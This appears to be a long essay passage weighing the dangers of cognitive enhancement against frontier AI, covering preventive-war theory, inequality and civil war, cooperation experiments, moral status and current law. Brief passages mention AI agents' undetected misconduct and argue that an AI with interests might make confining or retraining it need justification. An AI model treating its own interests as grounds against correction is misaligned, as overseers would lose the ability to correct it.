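A slow shift in power is less dangerous than a fast one because the rising state has time to compensate its rival. Suppose the declining state values benefits 3% less for each year it must wait, and the rising state concedes everything until it reaches full strength. In the earlier example, a steady rise from a 30% to a 60% chance of winning could then pass peacefully if it took about three years or more. A rise from 30% to 100% would have to take about 20 years. Few governments would concede that much, so the shifts would probably have to take longer to be safe. An equally large shift is therefore more likely to cause war if it comes from AI, which could open a gap within months, than from enhancement, which would take decades.

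Once a gap stops growing, neither state has this reason to fight. If the stronger state always has a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 76 from a war and the weaker state 4. Both would do better under any division that gave the weaker state between 4 and 24. The likely result is peace on the stronger state's terms, which is closer to domination than to war. Powell's one exception is that a state may fight to eliminate a threat if maintaining enough forces to deter it forever would cost more than the war.

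If every country stopped developing AI, any existing gap would stay fairly stable. If the leading country stopped alone, it would become the declining state and might be tempted to attack the rival about to overtake it. If nobody stopped and AI began to automate its own development, the balance of power could shift further and faster than in either case. The theory of preventive war therefore favours a slowdown that all the rivals share, and it supports the gap argument mainly against delays that only some of them observe.

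A rising state can also protect itself by limiting or sharing its new strength. Fearon notes that when a European power gained territory, it was expected to let its rivals make gains too, and sometimes did. Sharing AI or enhancement could serve the same purpose.

Transfers can create a commitment problem too, if what one side gives up is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. The Soviet Union then invaded. A country might have the same fear about surrendering computer chips under an AI treaty. Powell shows that a concession can lead to war if it suddenly shifts the balance of power, but that a series of small concessions need not. Governments might therefore reach an agreement more safely if they gave up their chips in stages.

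### Hidden strength and surprise attacks

States also go to war because they disagree about who is stronger. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders refused to make real concessions to Japan because they were confident of defeating it. The Japanese understood Russia's weaknesses and their own recently reformed army much better. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, since the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing explanation would have given away Japan's plans.

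AI could make such mistakes more common. A government that could disable a rival's power grid would have a reason to keep that ability secret, because proving it would show the rival which weaknesses to repair. The rival might then refuse a compromise it would have accepted had it known about the ability. A hidden gap could therefore cause a war that a visible gap of the same size would not.

The ability to disable an enemy's weapons in a surprise attack would add another danger, because each state would be afraid to let the other strike first. Under Powell's model, if a war destroys 20% of the benefits, no agreement is safe once striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Two equally powerful states could face this problem, so it depends more on which abilities AI provides than on who has the best model. Fearon doubts that first-strike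 advantages have often been large enough to cause war on their own, but thinks they make other disputes harder to settle.

### Inequality between groups

The commitment problem also applies inside countries, and Powell's examples include coups and civil wars. A ruling group that expects to lose power may use force while it still can. Some of the best evidence on whether inequality leads to such violence comes from studies of ethnic groups. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) found that in highly unequal societies, both rich and poor groups fight more often than groups whose wealth is close to the national average.

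Their data on ethnic politics covered 733 groups in 155 countries. They had no worldwide records of income by ethnic group, so they estimated each group's output per person by placing maps of where the groups lived over a grid of economic output in 1990. They then identified groups for which a rebel organisation had fought in the group's name and many members had taken part. They concentrated on the years after the Cold War.

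*Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* gives reasons why both poor and rich groups might rebel. Poor groups may blame the state for holding them back, while rich groups may resent paying for poorer regions, as in Slovenia and Croatia before they left Yugoslavia. Resentment helps leaders recruit fighters, though a rebellion also needs money and organisation. This suggests that an enhanced minority might be the side to rebel, for instance if it resented paying most of the taxes.

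Many earlier studies had found little connection between inequality and civil war. *Square Pegs in Round Holes* (Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, 2014) argues that they relied on unsuitable measures such as the Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality across a whole country. Suppose half of a country's people earn 10 and half earn 20. The Gini coefficient is the same whether two ethnic groups each include high and low earners or one group has all the high earners, but the country is more likely to divide along ethnic lines in the second case.

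The same probably applies to intelligence. Enhanced children would have no obvious common cause if they came from every class and ethnic group, but differences in ability would reinforce an existing division if they came mostly from one. Today's polygenic scores make such a concentration more likely because they are most accurate for people of European ancestry.

But a correlation between inequality and war does not show that one causes the other. Fighting before 1990 might have made some groups poor and also more likely to fight again. The economic data are also bad for some countries, such as Myanmar, where they show almost no difference between the centre and much poorer outlying regions. The findings remained similar when the researchers changed the sample and the method, which makes them more credible but doesn't rule out other causes.

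They are also hard to extend to very large gaps in intelligence. Wealth is a different kind of advantage from intelligence, and every group that rebelled could raise an army with some hope of success. If one group were so superior that rebellion was hopeless, civil war might become less common even as resentment grew. The evidence therefore supports the claim that moderate gaps between groups can destabilise a country, but it is little help in predicting the effects of the extreme gaps that worry people most.

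### Intelligence and cooperation

Greater intelligence might make societies more stable. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, sorted volunteers into otherwise similar groups of higher or lower intelligence. The members of each group played repeated games for profit. The more intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run, especially in games where betraying a partner brought an immediate gain but a larger loss later.

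Suppose two players each get 3 points a round by cooperating, and a game lasts four rounds on average. If both cooperate throughout, each can expect 12 points. A player who betrays the other in the first round gets 5 points immediately, but the other then stops cooperating and each later round gives the betrayer only 1 point, for an expected total of 8. Betrayal looks attractive to anyone who considers only the first round. Many agreements between companies or states create a similar temptation.

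This experiment compared groups whose members had similar intelligence. In a newer experiment, closer to the situation that enhancement would create, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told some players their own and their partners' scores on a test of cognitive ability (*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*). This markedly reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The more intelligent players trusted their partners less after learning that their partners were less able.

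Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game in which both players do best by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. When the two options divided the money fairly evenly, knowing the scores disrupted coordination because the more intelligent players tried to impose the one they preferred. So people with higher ability may cooperate well with each other but badly with everyone else. Enhanced people might know who else was enhanced, and that knowledge could make cooperation worse even if the difference in ability was small.

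Three of the four researchers on the newer study also carried out the earlier one, so independent replications of both would be useful. The players had ordinary human abilities and risked only small sums in a laboratory. They couldn't threaten each other, form parties or pass laws. The results make distrust between enhanced and unenhanced people more plausible, but the step from distrust to the collapse of institutions is much larger.

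Comparisons of average IQ between countries can't settle whether more intelligent countries are more peaceful, because the best-known collections of national scores are based on disputed samples.

### Rising test scores

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many industrial countries during much of the twentieth century, a change known as the Flynn effect. The rise has since stopped or reversed in some countries. At that rate, a person who scored 100 at the start of a 50-year period would have scored about 85 by the standards used at the end. Societies did not divide into intelligent young people and less intelligent old ones as a result.

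This is reassuring about small improvements that reach most people, because the rise over half a century was larger than the 3 to 7 points that embryo selection might add today. But scores rose much more on some kinds of test than on others, so part of the rise may reflect familiarity with abstract puzzles rather than greater general ability. The rise was also spread across families, and each generation raised and taught the next. A gain of 50 points for a few children would be more than five times the usual difference between generations, and most of their classmates would not share it.

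Individuals already differ widely in intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 140 may live next door to someone with an IQ of 90, and they rarely see themselves as members of opposing groups. Very intelligent people are born into ordinary families, depend on other people's work and often lack wealth or power. This suggests that a wide range of intelligence can be harmless if it doesn't coincide with other divisions.

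### Whether enhancement would divide humanity

A participant in a forum discussion of adult intelligence enhancement argued that enhancement would create such a division. For the first time, rich people could buy greater intelligence, use it to become richer and then buy the next improvement. Money and ability would increasingly belong to the same families. The participant thought a gain of several dozen IQ points or more might create a gap like the one between modern humans and an earlier human species. Enhanced people might try to dominate the rest, or the rest might attack them out of fear.

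Others replied that new technologies usually become cheaper and spread. Enhancement might spread faster than most, because enhanced people could be more productive and need less health care, so everyone else would have a reason to help pay for it. One also questioned whether buying intelligence was worse than inheriting it by luck, since some people are already born at a genetic disadvantage.

The critic accepted that prices often fall but said how quickly a technology spreads matters. Mobile phones reached most of the world within a few decades. Clean running water, which some Romans had 2,000 years ago, is still unavailable to about a quarter of humanity, and private aircraft remain a luxury after more than a century. Religious objections could slow the spread of enhancement even where people could afford it. The critic thought a major conflict was conceivable even if everyone had access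 within 30 years.

A rough calculation suggests that enhancement would spread quickly within rich countries but slowly to poorer ones. Suppose a government pays $100,000 to enhance a child, who starts work at 20 and retires at 60. At an interest rate of 3%, the government would recover its money if the child paid nearly $8,000 more in tax each working year. A rich country might expect this from someone with an extra 50 IQ points. A country where most people earn less than $8,000 a year could not expect this, and many of its enhanced citizens might emigrate. The gap between countries could therefore last longer than the gap within rich ones, and any conflict over it could involve armies.

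Enhancing adults would make the problem more urgent because the gap could open within a few years. TsviBT's optimistic limit for adult gene editing was 30 to 45 points, much smaller than the gap between species that the critic had in mind. A gap that large would require iterated embryo selection or something more powerful, used for long enough that enhanced and unenhanced people rarely married each other.

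### From unrest to catastrophe

Even if a gap caused unrest, most unrest is not an existential catastrophe. Civil wars have killed millions of people and destroyed governments, but neighbouring countries usually survived, took in refugees and traded with whatever state emerged. The wars in Cederman and colleagues' data all left humanity able to recover. To become an existential catastrophe, a breakdown would have to spread much further or last much longer.

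Social breakdown could spread if a losing faction had nuclear weapons or an engineered disease, because the faction could harm people far from the fighting. Such weapons would also restore a kind of equality that Hobbes would have recognised, since a much less intelligent group could still kill the most intelligent one.

The breakdown would also have to affect many countries at once. A civil war in a state with few allies might remain local, but one in a nuclear power could draw in other countries. If most countries depended on a few AI companies, a conflict that cut off their services could disrupt hospitals, banks and food supplies on several continents at the same time. Countries with working alternatives to those services would be better able to help the rest recover.

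In the earlier illustration of the waiting rule, waiting became a mistake only if the delay added about 0.46 percentage points a year to existential risk. If one serious breakdown in 20 ended in existential catastrophe, the delay would have to cause such breakdowns at a rate of about 9% a year to reach that threshold. If half of them did, about 1% a year would be enough. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but the history of civil war gives little reason to assume that half of all breakdowns would be irreversible.

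Permanent domination could be an existential catastrophe even without a war. Past systems of domination have often weakened because the people on top needed workers and soldiers, quarrelled among themselves or came to sympathise with those below. Hume described one version of this in his remark about women breaking up the men's alliance. Members of an enhanced elite could still quarrel, fall in love or change sides, so their rule might well be long and harsh but would have trouble lasting forever. A ruler whose obedient AI did the work and the policing would need far fewer allies, so fewer people could end that rule by defecting.

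## Whether one standard can judge both enhancement and AI

An enhanced elite could come to dominate everyone else, and so could the owners of an obedient superintelligence. If society would forbid a company to take that risk with AI, it needs a reason to let parents or governments take it by enhancing children. Judging both technologies by one standard could mean applying the same rules to them, holding them to the same limit on risk, or only asking the same questions about each.

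### Three versions of the claim

A government could require a licence to create a mind far more capable than existing people, whether from embryos or computer chips. The best argument for identical rules is that the method shouldn't matter if the results are alike. The philosopher Allen Buchanan makes a similar argument about ways of enhancing people. He counts reading and farming as enhancements, points out that learning to read changes the structure of the brain, and denies that biomedical methods are especially problematic in themselves. Another philosopher, Neil Levy, compares giving pupils the concentration drug Ritalin with teaching them in smaller classes.

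*The case for biotechnological exceptionalism* (Heinrichs, 2021) uses Levy's example against him. Heinrichs imagines a school writing to parents that their child will now have 19 classmates instead of 29. He then imagines the school writing that it will instead give every pupil a dose of the drug each morning, with the same expected benefit. Even if the drug were free and had no side effects, parents would expect the school to ask them first. Schools often change children's surroundings without asking each family, but doctors need informed consent before they change a child's body.

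This justifies giving medicine some rules that software lacks, but it doesn't justify weaker rules for AI overall, because a change in people's surroundings can also kill them, as a polluted river can. The bigger problem with identical rules is that some safety measures suit only machines. For example, a rule that developers must be able to shut down anything dangerous they create would be sensible for AI but monstrous if applied to enhanced people.

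A common limit on risk would be more flexible, because each technology could have its own rules as long as neither exceeded the limit. The argument for it is that a death matters equally whether a machine or a person causes it. Suppose AI and enhancement would bring equal benefits, but AI carried a 1% chance of catastrophe and enhancement 0.01%. A government that allowed only AI could get the same benefits at a hundredth of the risk by allowing only enhancement.

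But the benefits are unlikely to be equal, and people reasonably accept more risk for a larger benefit. The limit would also have to cover enhancement as a whole. If each family's choice carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, any single choice would look safe, but a million of them would make a catastrophe almost certain.

Under the least demanding version of a single standard, people should ask the same questions about enhancement and AI but accept different answers. Governments already do this with medicines and dams. They ask how likely each is to fail and how many people a failure would kill, although only medicines are tested on volunteers. The Hastings Center's *Enhancing Humans* lists safety, coercion and fairness as the main considerations for enhancement, and all three apply just as well to AI. Someone could abuse this approach by citing a convenient difference to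 avoid an unwelcome answer, but they would have to name the difference, and others could then judge whether it matters.

### A family, a state and an AI company

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar calls an enhancement moderate if it keeps people's abilities within or just beyond what is currently possible for humans, and radical if it takes them far beyond that. Choosing among ten embryos might add 3 to 7 IQ points, which is clearly moderate. TsviBT's target IQ of 205 would be radical. Agar accepts some moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement because he fears that radically enhanced people would lose interest in their own past lives, and that everyone else would no longer understand their science.

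Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, replies that many moderate steps could add up to a radical change. Each generation would get used to its new abilities before the next went further, so nobody would be transformed suddenly. At 7 points a generation, reaching an IQ of 205 would take 15 generations, or nearly 400 years. AI companies also improve their models in steps, but the steps come every few months, which gives institutions far less time to adjust.

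The table applies six questions to a family choosing among ten embryos, a state that raises the IQ of many of its children by 50 points or more, and a company releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence.

| Question | One family | State programme | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large and fast is the change? | 3 to 7 IQ points, over about 20 years | 50 points or more, over about 20 years | Potentially large, within months |
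| Can anyone reverse it? | Not for the child, but society barely changes | No | The company can withdraw the model, but not downloaded copies or harm already done |
| Who faces the risk? | One child and her descendants | The children, their fellow citizens and other countries | Users, and potentially everyone |
| Can people detect and correct a failure? | Hardly, because one child's IQ reveals little about the method | Slowly, and only by means that respect people's rights | Faster, though OpenAI missed its agents' misconduct for two months |
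| Who consents? | The parents | Perhaps the parents, but no other country | Users, but nobody else |
| Who benefits? | Mostly the family | Mostly one country | Many users, and the owners most of all |

The state programme has more in common with the AI model than with the family's choice. The state programme and the AI model could each shift the balance of power between countries, endanger people who never agreed to it and repeat the same mistake many times. The family's choice does almost none of this. Scale therefore seems to matter more than whether a project uses biology or computing, and a common standard makes most sense for large projects of either kind.

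But if a million couples a year bought iterated selection, together they could have the same effect as a state programme, even though no single couple's child made a difference. Car pollution builds up in the same way, and governments respond by setting standards for all cars instead of judging each journey. For enhancement, they could track the total effect and pay for wider access if a gap appeared. TsviBT argues in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that society has a strong interest in equal access to this technology, partly because parents can also use it to prevent disease.

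### Rights, reproduction and eugenics

Developers can recall, confine or retrain a dangerous AI model, but enhanced people would have the same legal rights against such treatment as anyone else. This difference supports stricter checks on enhancement before birth, the last chance to prevent a mistake, and looser control afterwards. A society might reasonably accept lighter initial checks on AI and rely on close supervision later, but only if the supervision works.

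Society could still limit what enhanced people can do by limiting the power of any one person. A rule that nobody may launch nuclear weapons alone, or that presidents must leave office after two terms, applies to everyone, so it doesn't punish people for their genes. Governments could apply similar limits to AI systems. Such limits may be the best use of identical rules, because they restrain power without treating people as products.

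Strict checks before birth would conflict with reproductive freedom. In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the state sterilise repeat offenders and called having children "one of the basic civil rights of man". A right to have children doesn't obviously include a right to choose their genes, but it gives parents a claim that an AI company lacks. When a government stops a company from training a model, the company loses money and perhaps some freedom of speech, but these losses are less personal than limits on reproduction.

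The history of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, shows why this freedom matters. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. Officials had labelled many of them "feeble-minded", sometimes based on intelligence tests. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Both programmes relied on bad science, but they would have been wrong even if the science had been sound.

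This history counts far more against the state programme than against a family that chooses freely. In *New cause area*, TsviBT presents genetic selection as a way to empower parents, whose wishes will differ. But people can face pressure without any law. The Hastings Center warns that those who would rather refuse enhancement may have little choice once their competitors accept it. The history also counts against strict licensing. If officials had to approve a child's genes before birth to protect society from highly intelligent people, they would again be deciding which kinds of people may be born.

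No child can consent to embryo selection or editing before birth, but a mistake affects her differently in each case. If the parents had selected another embryo, they would have had a different child, so a mistake in selection doesn't make the child less healthy than she would otherwise have been. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. An edited child could have been born without the edit, so a mistake in editing may leave her worse off than she would have been.

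### Moral status

The argument from rights assumes that enhanced people would be everyone else's moral equals. Buchanan defended this view in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treats personhood as a threshold that anyone crosses if they can reason about how to act and answer to others for their actions. Some people reason better than others, but this doesn't give them stronger rights. Enhanced people would reason better still, but in his view they would remain persons like everyone else.

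Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, thinks there may be another threshold of moral status above people. He compares moral status to classes at a language school, where students in the intermediate class vary in ability but one who improves enough moves to the advanced class. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and people have more, so he thinks it unlikely that the series ends with people. He admits that nobody can describe the next level, and explains that beings who lack the necessary understanding never could. Ordinary people would have to trust those with superior minds, as students trust a mathematician.

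If Agar is right, radical enhancement could harm ordinary people even if the enhanced behaved perfectly. Many people accept painful experiments on monkeys to find cures for human diseases. Beings of higher status might have an equally good justification for experimenting on humans, and they would probably treat their own patients first, as humans do. He concludes that nobody should risk creating such beings, since nobody has a duty to. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, sympathises with the idea of a higher status but disputes that creating these beings would be wrong.

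Three examples are a weak basis for predicting a fourth level, particularly when the differences between them have obvious explanations. Rocks feel nothing, and sheep can't answer for their actions. People have also often wrongly claimed a higher status because of their supposedly superior intelligence, which is a good reason not to defer quickly to anyone who does so again. But Agar needs only a moderate probability, because the harm would be so great. His argument gives no reason to oppose embryo selection for a few IQ points, or even some radical changes. *Weak transhumanism* gives the example of someone who can run at 100 miles an hour.

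Agar's argument doesn't depend on biology. If a superintelligent machine could reason about right and wrong, it might also have a higher moral status than humans, and the same case against creating it would apply. Aligning it would then be morally awkward, because people would be training it to serve them when its own needs should come first.

Even a modest moral status for AI would weaken the contrast between people and machines. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own. If a model had interests, developers would need a justification for confining or retraining it. They might well have one, since pausing a program they can restart does much less harm than imprisoning a person for life. Political rights would be harder to grant, because if every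 copy of a model had a vote, its owner could win an election by making more copies.

### The reversal test

Someone who wants to hold back both technologies may simply be attached to the way things are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised the test for this bias that TsviBT borrowed. Under this test, anyone who rejects both more and less of something has to explain why the present level is the best.

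Such bias seems to be common. In a study that Bostrom and Ord cite, California electricity customers chose among combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with very reliable service wanted to keep it, and only 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those other customers, 58% wanted to keep their service and 6% preferred the more reliable one.

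The reversal test is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks a safe, affordable increase in everyone's intelligence would do harm, because hardly anyone wants people to be less intelligent. Bostrom and Ord also apply it to unequal access, asking critics who object that only the rich would become cleverer whether the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage. They concede that an objection based on equality need not be a sign of bias, because if someone's position in society is average, either raising or lowering it makes society less equal.

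The same challenge is easier to answer for AI. Someone who thinks the world was safer with the AI of 2022 can say so, and making AI weaker wouldn't damage anyone's brain. Supporters of a halt who would keep existing models would find the challenge harder to answer, but they could reply that people already have some experience with these models, while the dangers of stronger ones are unknown.

A version of the test also applies to people who oppose any slowdown. Because AI is advancing, leaving it alone means keeping its present pace, not its present level. Anyone who thinks a slower pace would be worse should say whether a faster one would be better. If they think it wouldn't be, they should explain why competition between companies has produced the best pace.

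Bostrom and Ord accept that transition costs can be a good reason to leave things alone. The metric system is better than American units, but switching might cost the United States more than it gained. Risk can also be a good reason if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Both fit into one condition, under which a change is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × G − q × L − T > 0

Here q is the chance that the change goes badly, G is the gain if it goes well, L is the loss if it goes badly, and T is the loss from the transition itself. The numbers in the table are invented.

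| | Modest enhancement for everyone | Much stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if it goes well, G | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that it goes badly, q | 5% | 10% |
| Loss if it goes badly, L | 20 | 2,000 |
| Transition cost, T | 2 | 5 |
| Expected value | +6.5 | −115 |

The AI in this example offers ten times the gain but is still not worth the risk unless the chance of a bad outcome is below about 4.5%. Someone who accepts these numbers can, without bias, oppose both stronger AI and giving up the useful AI that exists. Radical enhancement might not be worth the risk for the same reason. Bostrom and Ord say their test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain the best one. The test therefore supports modest enhancement fairly well, but is a weak argument for an IQ of 205 or for superintelligence.

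They also expect the disruption from the transition to enhancement to be small and temporary, such as having to rewrite school curricula. This is reasonable for small gains that reach everyone. But if a rapid change started a war or let one group take permanent control, later benefits might never make up for the harm.

Bostrom and Ord devised a second thought experiment to take account of such drawbacks. A poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the original poison.

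An equivalent story about AI is less persuasive. Suppose a computer virus had weakened every AI system, developers had compensated with better models, and the virus was about to disappear. A cautious government could reasonably limit the models to their previous level, because limiting software is not wrong in the way that poisoning people is. So the original story may be persuasive partly because harming people is wrong, and less because intelligence is beneficial. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) also thinks the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they missed one way of answering it.

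### What the law already treats differently

The strictest laws cover heritable genome editing, in which scientists make changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants will inherit. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it. The European Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine forbids any intervention that aims to change descendants' genes. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, from considering proposals for heritable genome editing.

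China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he edited embryos to make children resistant to HIV. The economist Daron Acemoglu notes in The Manila Times that the same edit appears to make people more vulnerable to influenza and West Nile virus.

In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing, because nobody could yet make it safe. That moratorium would be far longer than any AI company's pause so far. But it would have little effect on most of the organisations' members, since they treat existing patients, whereas an AI company that pauses holds back its main product.

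Embryo selection is much easier to sell in the United States than in Britain. No US federal agency has to approve a polygenic score before a clinic uses it, and companies may offer one for IQ even though the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advises against it. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved.

The EU AI Act (2024) presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the same threshold as in Sanders's bill. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't need approval to release it. A developer that fails to meet these duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The Act also exempts research before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the rules cover a model that a company uses only internally. The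 separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, will not begin until December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

American federal policy relies more on promises. In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord. California and New York have passed binding laws, but these mostly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

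| Activity | Main rule | Does it need approval first? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing an embryo for birth, in most countries with a policy | Ban | Approval is usually impossible |
| Selecting an embryo for IQ, in the United States | Professional advice against it | No |
| Selecting an embryo for IQ, in Britain | Ban | Approval is impossible |
| Releasing a frontier model, in the European Union | Duties to test, reduce risks and report incidents | No |
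| Releasing a frontier model, under US federal policy | Voluntary accord | No |

Enhancement by gene editing faces a stricter standard than AI. A scientist who wants to edit one child's genes needs permission that almost no government will give, but a company may release a model to hundreds of millions of people without asking for permission. Medical researchers also normally need their subjects' consent and an ethics committee's approval, while AI companies routinely test new features on the public.

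The United States holds embryo selection to a looser standard than Europe holds large AI models. Companies selling embryo selection can keep their methods secret and have no comparable duty to assess the effects on society. This seems reasonable for a gain of a few IQ points, because the choice endangers nobody outside the family. The non-identity problem also gives lawmakers some reason to be stricter about editing than about selection. It is harder to defend rules that treat a risk to one child more strictly than a risk to everyone.

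Acemoglu thinks heritable editing will be easier to govern than AI, because respected scientific academies and the FDA already have the expertise, while the new AI safety institutes lack authority over the industry. He wants edits to face stricter tests than medicines do, private sales to be banned, and any edit that proves beneficial to be free for everyone. If the same rules applied to AI, no company could sell access to a frontier model, and the industry would lose the income that pays for developing these models.

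Acemoglu wants, in part, to stop billionaires from adding biological privileges to their economic ones, but a ban on selling edits would not be enough. Iterated selection could produce far larger gains than any edit available today by choosing among unedited embryos, so laws that prohibit only the modification of genes might not cover it.
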